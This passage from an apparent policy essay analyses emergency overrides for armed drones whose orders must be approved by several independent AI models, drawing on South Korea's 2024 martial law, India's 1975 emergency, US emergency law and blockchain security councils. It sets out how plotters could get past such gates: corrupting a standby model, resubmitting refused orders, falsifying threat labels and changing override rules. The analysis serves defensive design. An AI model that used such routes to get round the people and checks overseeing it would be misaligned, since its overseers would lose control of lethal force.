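| Every two months after that | 80% | 240 | 61 |

The 80% rule takes effect after six or seven months. Ending an emergency and declaring a new one wouldn't reset the required share, which falls only gradually, at the same pace as it rose. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all the government's documents. Otherwise the government could hide its mistakes to win the next vote.

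Ackerman's scheme requires larger majorities to renew an emergency the longer it lasts. A government that controls 55% of the seats could renew an ordinary emergency for years, but under this scheme it would need opposition votes within about three months. Legislators who supported the emergency at the start can also vote to end it later without looking weak. The drawback is that a fifth of the members could end a justified emergency, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

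Even an 80% threshold protects little if the government decides who gets to vote. Hitler's Enabling Act won about 83% of the votes cast, but those votes came from less than 70% of all elected members. Ackerman's scheme could set its thresholds as a share of all elected members instead of votes cast. Members could then end an emergency by staying away, which may be reasonable when the vote is on continuing exceptional powers.

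Legislators can also let an emergency lapse but keep its powers. *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament did this in 2017 by putting several emergency measures into permanent law just before the emergency laws expired. These included warrantless restrictions on movement and the forced closure of places of worship. A legislature could similarly let an override expire after voting the day before to lower the ordinary threshold from four of five models to two of five.

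Huq and Ginsburg, in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, distinguish the sudden collapse of a democracy, often through a coup or misused emergency powers, from slow erosion through changes that may each look harmless. Requiring rising majorities to extend an emergency addresses a danger between the two, a temporary power that lasts too long, but it is too slow to stop a coup. At 100 orders a day, the first vote in Ackerman's scheme could come after 700 orders, or 1,400 if the legislature wasn't sitting. For an override of the models, the votes would have to come after hours and days instead of weeks and months.

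### South Korea's six hours

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law but requires the president to lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demand this. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes are enough. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law under this rule on the night of 3 December 2024.

- **About 10:30 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on television. Police moved to close off the Assembly, and some members climbed the walls to get in.
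- **About 11:25 p.m.** The army chief, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's.
- **About 11:50 p.m.** Special forces began landing at the Assembly by helicopter.
- **About 12:30 a.m.** Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where staff had blocked the corridors with furniture.
- **About 1 a.m.** The 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to withdraw soon afterwards.
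- **About 4:30 a.m.** The cabinet lifted martial law.

The vote was unanimous, but it would have failed if the soldiers had kept out just 40 of those 190 members, leaving 150, one short of the number needed. The trial court later found that Yoon had sent troops and police to seize the legislature and arrest his opponents, according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

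Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, says martial law failed partly because of the troops' "hesitant, lukewarm response", the citizens who rushed to the Assembly and the determination of its members. An officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes because he didn't know what they were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his commander had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court also credited the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

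The officers' reluctance may have allowed enough members to reach the chamber and vote, and the legal limit gave those officers a clear moment at which President Yoon's order lost its authority. Drones that obeyed Yoon's signature could have sealed the building before midnight. In an automated force, the gate would have to cancel an override as soon as the legislature voted to end the emergency, and members would need a lawful way to vote without having to reach one particular building.

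A separate check had already failed that evening, the requirement that Yoon let his cabinet deliberate before he declared martial law. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that he called in 11 cabinet members, several of whom testified that he just told them what he had decided. He left out nine others or notified them too late. Officials later signed a proclamation to cover the lapse, then destroyed it. A gate that required the signatures before the declaration would have prevented this kind of backdating, but it couldn't have ensured that the cabinet genuinely deliberated.

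The courts have punished Yoon heavily, but slowly. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove him from office in April 2025, four months after the declaration, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, while Yoon says he only meant to alert the public that the opposition was obstructing his government. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

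In a final judgment in July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate. On 19 November the court held for the first time that the martial law episode was an insurrection, according to the Korean news report *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단* (최, 2026). That ruling was in the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, so it isn't a final conviction of Yoon. Justice Oh Kyung-mi, who dissented on part of Han's case, wrote that cabinet deliberation had become a tool for making unlawful martial law look legal.

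The court sent Han's case back for reconsideration. It accepted that he took part in the insurrection after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed cutting off power and water to news organisations. But it found too little proof of guilt in his earlier efforts to gather ministers for a meeting, Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports. Investigators would face the same difficulty with an official who helped prepare an override, because an honest official would also call the right people to a meeting.

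Yoon may also have used the armed forces to try to cause an emergency that he, as president, was entitled to declare. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23, but still found that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers said the flights were a response to the rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been sending south.

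### India tightens its rules after 1975

India is an example of what a legislature may change after an emergency power is abused. On 12 June 1975, a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to parliament. Late on 25 June, the president signed an emergency proclamation at her request, citing "internal disturbance". The cabinet did not approve it until the next morning, after police had begun arresting opposition leaders.

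The emergency lasted 21 months. The government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people. With many of the government's opponents in prison, Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing the emergency and postponed the election due in 1976. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment while the emergency suspended their rights. Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost.

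In response, the new parliament passed the 44th Amendment, which rewrote the emergency clause. "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance", so strikes and protests no longer qualify. The president can proclaim an emergency only after receiving the cabinet's decision in writing. Both houses must approve the emergency within one month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and must renew it every six months for it to continue. The lower house can end it by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting to consider ending it. The amendment also restored court review and protected the right to life and liberty from suspension.

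No government has declared a national emergency in India since then. The amendment is probably part of the reason, but so is the 1977 election, which showed later leaders that they could lose office over an emergency. They have also had other tools, including preventive detention and the central government's power to take over a state's government. The two-thirds rule alone might not have stopped Gandhi, whose party held about two-thirds of the lower house in 1975.

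A state that writes an override for armed force could copy the requirement for a written cabinet decision and the narrower grounds for declaring an emergency. It would be harder to copy how Indians got these protections, because the government that had abused the power allowed a fair election and accepted defeat. Gandhi had also used the emergency to remove the courts' power to review it. A law on overrides should therefore forbid anyone from changing its limits while an override is in force.

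### How the National Emergencies Act lost its brake

In the 1970s, a US Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that together they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the president declare an emergency alone but allowed Congress to end it by a majority vote in each house on a resolution that did not need the president's signature.

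The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out that method in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, which held that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. The president who declared an emergency can now veto a resolution ending it, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

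In 2019, Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency over the border with Mexico, by 245–182 in the House and 59–41 in the Senate. Those votes would have ended the emergency under the 1976 wording, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds needed.

The act's other limits are weak too. Emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, but renewal takes only a notice, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The act also requires each house of Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but for decades Congress mostly did not do so. About 50 emergencies were in force in early 2026. Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so the number overstates how far American government has departed from its normal rules, but it does show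 how little an annual expiry achieves when the president who uses the powers can also renew them.

Posner and Vermeule treat the National Emergencies Act as evidence that law cannot restrain a president. The way it failed suggests a more specific fault, which is that an emergency continues unless opponents can gather a very large majority, whereas in Ackerman's scheme it ends unless supporters can. In a Senate of 100, the president and 34 senators can keep an American emergency going indefinitely. Under Ackerman's final rule, 21 senators could end it. Congress could reverse the default without violating *Chadha* by passing a law that ends every emergency after, say, 30 days unless Congress approves it. Such bills have had support in both parties, but a president is unlikely to sign one willingly.

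American courts have sometimes enforced the scope of an emergency power even when Congress could not end the emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents can use only after declaring an emergency, does not allow them to impose tariffs. The decision struck down a central part of Trump's economic policy, a stronger check than one would expect from Posner and Vermeule's argument. But the judges had time to consider a trade case, which they might not have in an armed crisis. By the time they ruled, the tariffs had been in effect for about a year, and the government had collected well over $100 billion. The ruling left the emergencies in place, and Trump immediately announced new tariffs under another law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

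### Approval after the fact

Importers could at least ask for their money back. Some laws go further and provide for later correction. They let officials act first in an urgent case but require them to seek approval soon afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act limits how police can use live facial recognition and similar systems in an emergency. Police may use them in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent threat to life, and only where national law allows it. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In a justified urgent case they can start without it, but must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours at most. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The 24-hour deadline applies to the request, not the decision, so scanning may continue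 for longer before anyone outside the police has ruled on it.

American law has a similar procedure for spying on suspected foreign agents. The attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance but must tell a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court at the time. The government then has seven days to apply for an ordinary order. If the court refuses, the surveillance stops, and the government generally can't use what it has learned as evidence. Congress extended the deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Even a time limit that starts out reasonable can grow this way, through extensions that each look modest.

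These procedures work fairly well when a later refusal can take away most of what the officials gained. Police who have to delete the images can't use them, and a prosecutor who can't use a recording in court has less reason to order one improperly. The correction is still incomplete, because an officer can't be made to forget what a recording contained. After lethal force, a later refusal can reverse almost nothing. If a judge decides the next morning that the drones should not have fired at the power station, the ruling may help the victims' families and discourage the next minister, but it can't undo the deaths.

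Reviewers may also go easy on the minister when they examine an order after the attack. A refusal at that point can no longer prevent deaths and amounts mainly to accusing an official of killing people unlawfully. A committee that must keep working with the same minister may prefer to find the order reasonable. A long record of approvals would then be poor evidence that the orders were sound.

The remaining purpose of later review is deterrence, which is weakest when a plot is most likely to succeed. If courts would punish 90% of failed seizures of power and none of the successful ones, a plotter with a 10% chance of success would face an 81% chance of punishment. If obedient drones raised the chance of success to 70%, the chance of punishment would fall to 27%. South Korea's courts could sentence Yoon because the National Assembly survived his declaration of martial law.

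Automation might cut the wait for review from days to minutes. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use and software that automatically flags suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a special court or a legislative committee. Faster review would limit how many further orders a misused override could release, but it wouldn't help the people harmed by the first order.

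A law could instead set different rules for orders that can be undone and orders that can't. At the power station, the commander might be allowed to send the drones to the site, film the gunmen and block the road at once, subject to approval within the hour, but would need a judge's approval before ordering the drones to fire. If the gunmen were already killing staff, more people could die during the wait, so the law might allow immediate fire to protect someone under attack. Even steps that look reversible need limits on where they can be used, because drones could surround a parliament and prevent a vote without firing at anyone.

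## Technical limits on an override

Separate rules for orders that can be undone would also make false blocks rarer. Several other measures would do the same, and a state should consider them before it limits the override itself.

### Ways to need the override less

CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, safety guidance for chemical plants, recommends choosing safeguards that workers won't normally have to bypass. It also warns against relying on one device for two dangers that need opposite responses, such as a valve that must close in one emergency and open in another. The bottom valve at Illiopolis was such a device, and armed drones are too, since they should stay still during a coup and move during an attack. Designers can make this conflict less frequent but can't remove it.

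The gate could require fewer approvals for defensive or reversible acts, such as three of five to film the gunmen or block a road, but four of five before the drones fire. Suppose 80 of a state's 100 daily orders are reversible, and each model wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate orders, as before. False blocks would fall from about 310 a year to about 70. But an illegitimate order for a reversible step would get through once in 117 attempts instead of once in 2,200. The lower threshold still shouldn't apply near parliaments, courts or broadcasters.

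Some blockchains already require more approvals for stronger emergency actions. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reviews committees that hold emergency powers over blockchain systems. On one system, Scroll, any three of the 12 council members could pause activity, but changing the code took nine. The council of another system, reviewed by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024), can impose a "soft freeze" of up to 12 hours, but a longer freeze requires more signatures.

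Spare models would help with outages. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a similar arrangement for the systems that shut down reactors. If there are four sensor channels and any two can trigger a shutdown, engineers can take one out of service and the rest still work as a two-of-three system. If there are only three, engineers set the channel under test to signal a shutdown, so a signal from one other channel is enough to trigger it. This makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely, which is the safer error for a reactor, but counting a missing AI model as an approval would risk letting a dangerous action through.

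If a rule requires four of five models to approve and one model becomes unavailable, a sixth on standby could replace it without raising the rate of false blocks or false approvals. If all six voted instead and four approvals were still enough, false approvals would nearly triple, to about one in 790.

A standby model costs money and needs another independent supplier. An official could also use the swap to get rid of a model that refuses. The gate should therefore switch only when a model stops responding, and an outside body should approve the standby in advance. A plotter who corrupted the standby could still activate it by cutting a link, but would gain only one vote.

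Many false blocks need a correction instead of an override. At the power station, Model B refused because the commander had cited an expired decree. If a newer decree existed, the commander could attach it and resubmit the order within minutes. Ardagna and colleagues include a slower kind of correction in their design for hospital records. The software logs every unplanned exception, and supervisors then decide whether to allow such requests routinely, under conditions or not at all. In their example, a cleaner looks up a patient's disease to choose how to clean surgical equipment. The supervisor would write a rule allowing this, so the next cleaner wouldn't need an exception.

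Resubmission needs a limit, because a plotter could keep submitting a refused request until it passed. If each attempt had an independent 0.046% chance of getting past a four-of-five rule, the chance of at least one success would be about 4.5% over 100 attempts and about 37% over 1,000. The gate could accept a second attempt only if the evidence had changed, and show the models all the earlier refusals.

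The last measure is a fallback mode in which the drones hold their position and the commander may send soldiers instead. The state has to keep enough trained soldiers near the places it most needs to protect, and some may die doing a job that drones could have done. The soldiers' radios and vehicles must also work when the gate doesn't. Microsoft similarly recommends that emergency administrator accounts, which organisations use when ordinary sign-in fails, not depend on the outside sign-in services whose failure could lock everyone out.

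### Scope that the weapon enforces

An override with a narrow scope does less damage if someone misuses it. The limits work best when the drones' own controllers enforce them, because a plotter who took over the release gate would still have to change the drones' software. A controller could check an order's location, target type and end time, and reject any order outside the limits, even if a minister had signed it.

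Whether a limit on an override works depends on how programmers write it. Ardagna and colleagues distinguish permissions, any one of which can allow a request, from restrictions, which every request must satisfy. If one permission lets the minister release drones near the border, another could still allow their release in the capital. A restriction that limits overrides to releasing drones near the border would prevent this. Their hospital design also includes denials that no emergency can override. A state could use such denials to keep drones away from its legislature and courts, but human guards would then have to defend those buildings against gunmen.

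The scope of an override can also depend on how the models voted. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a similar limit for rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and use automatic checks to show that the results are correct. Under the strictest arrangement, a rollup's council may act only if those checks provably fail, for instance because two checking programs give contradictory results. Even then, the council can only choose one of the answers already proposed.

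A gate could similarly allow an override only if at least one model had approved the order. With five independent models that each wrongly approve 10% of illegitimate orders, about 59% of those orders would get no approvals, so the minister could not release them. But the state would most need an override when a shared fault made all five models refuse a lawful order, and this rule would block it in that case.

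Some limits require human judgement. US nuclear plants may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if this is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate step within the licence is immediately apparent. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a senior operator or someone with a similar licence must approve the departure first. The exception goes back to a 1982 proposal, the NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*, which responded to rules that allowed no departures. A software gate can't determine whether an override is immediately needed. To check that someone has tried the alternatives, it can block the override until the models have answered or timed out and any standby has been tried.

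### Keys in separate institutions

If separate institutions hold the keys, a plotter has to win over more than one. Buterin's model gives a sense of when such an override is worth having. Each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong decisions and failing to sign right ones. Let p be the chance that the automatic system fails. If a majority of seven people can always overrule the system, the chance of a wrong result is 0.27% whatever p is. If overruling it takes six of eight people, the chance is roughly

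0.0381p + 0.0000234

The first term covers cases where the system fails and at least three members are broken, so the council can't correct the failure. The second covers cases where at least six are broken and can force a wrong result themselves. With no override, the chance is p.

Of the three, control by simple majority is best only if the automatic system fails more than about 7% of the time. The six-of-eight override is best when the failure rate is between 7% and about one in 41,000, and no override is best below that. A four-of-five rule that wrongly blocks 0.85% of lawful orders would fall in the middle range. The comparison is rough because the model weights all failures equally and doesn't include an opponent who chooses when to strike.

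Buterin also warns that council members can fail together, through collusion, coercion or a common hack. He therefore wants enough members from outside the main organisation to block any decision. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) shows how far formal and actual control can differ. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes its decisions largely through votes recorded on a blockchain. Across 52 DAOs, the representative with the most delegated votes held a median of about 42% of them. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate it, one representative alone could meet the minimum turnout for a valid vote. The turnout rule therefore did little to ensure broad agreement, although that representative could not necessarily pass a proposal alone.

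Giving the two keys separate owners isn't enough if one person can end up holding both, as at Delaware City. Each institution should sign the particular order with its own equipment. Microsoft advises organisations to have at least two emergency accounts, store their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, and use a different sign-in method from the one administrators normally use. It also says staff should rehearse at least every 90 days, and any device they need should be able to connect over two networks that won't fail for the same reason.

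Microsoft's main worry, though, is a lockout, in which every administrator needs approval to activate their powers and nobody is left who can give it. A concurrence requirement can produce the same kind of deadlock. To avoid this, Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts be permanently active, have credentials that never expire and be exempt from the access policies that could block them. That is sensible for a company that might lose access to its email, but with armed force it would give full power to anyone who opened the safe holding the credentials. A state could keep the credentials permanently valid but let their holders use them only to request an override, which would still need a second institution's signature and would still expire.

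Collecting several signatures also takes time. The 12-member council of Arbitrum, a large rollup, can make emergency changes with nine signatures and no waiting period, while the ordinary route takes about 17 days. But L2BEAT reports that even the council's actions take at least 24 hours on average, because members check proposals carefully and some don't like signing under pressure. Careful checking can catch mistakes, as when members of Scroll's council found a wrongly configured permission in a proposed change, but a council this slow couldn't respond to an attack.

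### Delay, expiry and quotas

Madhwal and colleagues point out that a delay period prevents an action only if someone notices the problem and someone with the authority to cancel the action does so before time runs out. Drift had no delay, but a delay that nobody monitored would have been little better.

Buterin suggests letting any single council member postpone withdrawals for a week or two while the others decide. This makes objecting easy, but one member could hold up every decision, much as one deputy could in the Polish Sejm. A state could let one keyholder pause an override for a fixed time, after which the other two could go ahead, but it might lose a battle during even a short pause.

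Automatic expiry ends overrides that people forget to turn off, like the wooden blocks at Illiopolis. CCPS recommends timers that restore an interlock after a set period, and reassessing any bypass that lasts many hours, since plant conditions may have changed. An industrial safety standard that Schneider Electric reproduces requires plants to tell operators the maximum time a bypass may last. A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. The equivalent for a gate might be to keep most of the drones at base while an override is open.

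A time limit on an override is weak if whoever invoked it can immediately invoke it again. On Optimism, another rollup, a foundation can quickly pause the system without waiting for the council. The pause ends after six months, and the foundation can't repeat it unless the council agrees. On Scroll, according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, a minority of the council could lift a pause early. But a time limit may also end the protection during a real emergency. Drones that lose contact with the gate also need a reliable clock of their own, or an enemy could end the override by tampering with the time signal.

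Quotas limit how often officials can use an override. Under a four-of-five rule with 100 orders a day, legitimate overrides would average about 26 a month, so a monthly quota of two would run out in the first few days. Under a three-of-five rule, they would average less than one a month, and the same quota would be too small in about one month in 22. A quota therefore works only if false blocks are already rare. An enemy could also provoke two small emergencies to use up the quota before a large attack.

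A cap on the number of weapons each override releases might be more useful, because a plotter may need only one override. If an override could release no more than 2% of the drones at a time, and nobody could use several overrides at once, a plotter would have far fewer than the 10% that Davidson thought enough for a coup. The cap would also leave the state weaker against an invasion.

### Notice, records and changes to the override

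A plotter gains a lot if nobody else knows about an override for a few hours. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to tell the regulator within an hour about an emergency departure from their technical rules. Microsoft recommends an automatic alert whenever anyone signs in to an emergency account, followed by a review of whether the use was a drill, an emergency or misuse. An hour would be too slow for an override, so a gate could alert a court, the opposition's leaders and the legislature at the moment of release.

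Notice could also reveal military plans. Taiko, another rollup, has a milder version of this problem, because publishing an emergency fix could show thieves the flaw. It encrypts emergency proposals until they take effect, but gives council members keys to read them. A gate could similarly tell the public that an override was open while giving the details only to a court and a legislative committee. L2BEAT warns that Taiko's members have poor tools for checking the encrypted proposals. Reviewers of an override might likewise be able to decrypt an order but not tell what it would do.

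An unalterable log would stop officials from rewriting the record later, as South Korean officials tried to do with their backdated proclamation. Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry's text that changes if anyone alters that text. If several institutions keep copies, an official who edits one entry has to change every later entry in every copy to hide the edit. The log can't show whether the stated reasons were true. Madhwal and colleagues note that a public record lets people audit a privileged power but doesn't remove it.

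An override must not be able to change its own rules. Otherwise a plotter could use it once to remove the expiry, widen the scope or add a friendly keyholder, and the other limits would offer little protection. The gate could reject any change to its keys, scope, clock or log while an override was open. At other times, changes could require a long wait and a legislative vote. One body could review the changes together, because delegations of emergency power can be dangerous in combination.

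Scroll is a warning here too, because the team that ran the system dissolved its security council by its own decision, although part of the council's job was to check that team. L2BEAT thinks a public vote should have come first. It also thinks the standard seven-day delay was too short for such a change and would have preferred at least 30 days. With a delay that long, however, a state couldn't quickly repair a faulty override during a war. If an attack killed two of three keyholders, the survivor couldn't appoint replacements, so the state would need to name deputies in advance.

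### When emergency authority becomes permanent

These controls matter more in combination than alone. Madhwal and colleagues ask whether an emergency power remains a narrow safety measure or becomes a lasting alternative centre of power. Their answer depends on five properties:

- which operations the power can affect
- whether it starts automatically, at a set trigger or at someone's discretion
- whether one person, a group or a fixed mechanism controls it
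- whether it is temporary and others can revoke it
- whether others can audit its use and then approve, reverse or replace it.

The grid of scope and authority used for blockchain overrides covers only part of this list. An override with a narrow scope and several keyholders could still become permanent if it never expired and nobody could remove the keyholders.

Optimism's foundation does fairly well on the test because it can only pause the system, the pause expires, and the council can lift the pause early and revoke the foundation's power to impose one. The power that Scroll's team kept over fee settings, which nobody had designed for emergencies, does badly. During one incident, the team raised two fee multipliers over six days, and users overpaid. Scroll's council was formally responsible for protecting users but could not monitor those settings.

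Madhwal and colleagues also describe how the lending system Aave paused some of its markets in November 2023 after a security flaw was found, then left the recovery to its ordinary voting process. At Compound, another lending system, an upgrade that voters approved in 2021 sent out tokens by mistake. A power to pause can't reverse transfers like these, and the fix had to go through the same slow approval process as the faulty upgrade. The team chose these cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how often any of the five properties prevents abuse. A designer can therefore use the test to decide what to examine, but not how strict to make each limit.

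### A worked design

Suppose a state uses a four-of-five rule and allows one override. The defence minister, a duty judge from the highest court, and a legislative committee chair chosen by the opposition each hold a key. Any two can open the override for six hours. During that time the drones accept a commander's orders without the models' approval, but only to repel an external attack. To enforce this, their controllers allow fire only at sea or within 30 kilometres of the border. Any keyholder can close the override, which returns the drones to the ordinary rule. Air defences can shoot down missiles without anyone's approval.

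Suppose a foreign armoured column crosses the border before dawn and a cyberattack cuts off two of the models. The minister signs within two minutes and the judge within ten, and the drones can then engage the column. At 40 kilometres an hour, it has travelled about seven kilometres by then. If each of the three keyholders is independently reachable 90% of the time, at least two will be reachable 97.2% of the time. Over two days of fighting, the state needs two signatures eight times, so there is about a 20% chance that the override lapses at least once. Starting each renewal an hour early would reduce that risk. But the override no longer covers the column if it gets more than 30 kilometres inside the country.

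Suppose a faulty update disables two models, and gunmen then attack the power station. The override can't release the drones because the gunmen are not a foreign army and the station is far from the border. The commander has to rely on standby models or send soldiers. The designers intended this, but it may give the gunmen more time to do damage. After a few such incidents, commanders would probably ask for the override to cover more situations.

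In a hypothetical false alarm, radar shows dozens of small boats approaching the coast in formation at night. Three models refuse to authorise force because the boats haven't fired. The minister and the judge believe an invasion has begun and open the override, but the boats are carrying refugees. The committee chair closes the override 20 minutes later, after the drones have killed people. If each keyholder had an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, at least two of the three would make it 2.8% of the time. Because they all see the same radar picture, the true figure could be close to 10%.

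In an attempted seizure of power, the head of government wants drones to seal off parliament. The minister signs on request, so the head of government needs only one more key. If the judge and the committee chair each have an independent 10% chance of giving in to threats or deception, the chance that at least one gives in is 19%. Even with two keys, the controllers reject the order because parliament is more than 30 kilometres from the border. The head of government would have to change the drones' software or use human troops, who might refuse.

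The design handles the false alarm worst, because both signatures are genuine, the boats are inside the permitted area, and the six-hour limit expires long after the harm occurs. CCPS warns that time pressure on people authorising work can create a "seems OK to proceed" mindset, and adding keyholders won't help much if they all rush. The seizure fails mainly because of the border limit, since a 19% chance of getting the second key would be far too high if that key were the only safeguard.

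### A delay long enough to object, or short enough to defend

A government might not accept the border limit for long, because foreign attacks don't always begin at the border. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. A state that feared a similar attack would want its override to work everywhere, including in the capital. It would then need another way to stop the head of government from using the override there.

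A delay could do this if it gave people enough time to object, but no single delay period is both long enough for a legislature and short enough for defence. South Korea's National Assembly needed about two and a half hours to vote against martial law. An armoured column could travel 100 kilometres in that time, and a missile would need only minutes to reach its target. A ten-minute delay might be bearable for defence, but the legislature would barely have heard the news by the time it ended.

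Blockchain designers deal with this conflict by limiting which problems an override can fix, instead of delaying it. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* asks the most mature rollups to give users at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change takes effect, but it lets the council immediately fix flaws that software has detected on the blockchain, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. The 30 days give people time to judge a change for themselves, and they have less to judge if software can already establish that the council is fixing a real flaw.

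An override for armed force can likewise be limited in scope instead of delayed, but only where a machine can reliably check the conditions for using it. Radar can usually identify an incoming missile, and shooting one down does little to help a plotter. An "external attack" is much harder to verify. Gunmen in the capital might be foreign soldiers, local criminals or citizens whom the government calls foreign agents, and there is no evidence as conclusive as two contradictory proofs that could settle the question in ten minutes.

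If the override works anywhere that officials classify as under external attack, classifying the capital that way would let the drones operate there. A plotter would have to get the false classification accepted, but would no longer have to outlast a delay or alter the controllers. Suppose the head of government again has a 19% chance of getting a second key. With a delay in which objectors stop half of all illegitimate orders, the chance of success would be about 9.5%. With no delay and a classification system that is fooled 5% of the time, it would be about 1%. But if the defence ministry runs the classification system, the head of government can choose the classification, and the chance returns to 19%.

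*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a system with the same dependence in a less dangerous setting. The system infers the type of emergency from verified evidence and gives emergency access only to the medical records relevant to that type. Anyone who can falsify the evidence can therefore choose which records open. Madhwal and colleagues make a similar point about oracles, the outside data feeds that blockchain systems rely on. They argue that designers have to ask who selects a feed, who can replace it and what happens in a dispute, because the people who make these decisions hold authority over the system even if they never vote.

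A state could require agreement between several data feeds, including some that the ministry doesn't run, such as civilian air traffic radar or an ally's satellites. It could also bar keyholders from classifying the threat. Each extra check makes a false label less likely but increases the chance of missing a real attack. An ally whose data the state needs would also gain some power over the state's defence. A plotter could still provoke a real attack, which would make the label accurate. This might have happened if North Korea had responded to Yoon's drones with force.

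A mixed arrangement would avoid relying on one label for everything. Air defences could fire at missiles immediately, two keys could release drones near the border without a delay, and an override anywhere else could wait three hours while human troops responded. The delay would then apply in the places a plotter most needs to control. This arrangement works less well for a country like South Korea, whose capital is about 50 kilometres from the border. It also requires enough troops to hold out for three hours. A state that had replaced most of its soldiers with drones would be under strong pressure to shorten the wait.
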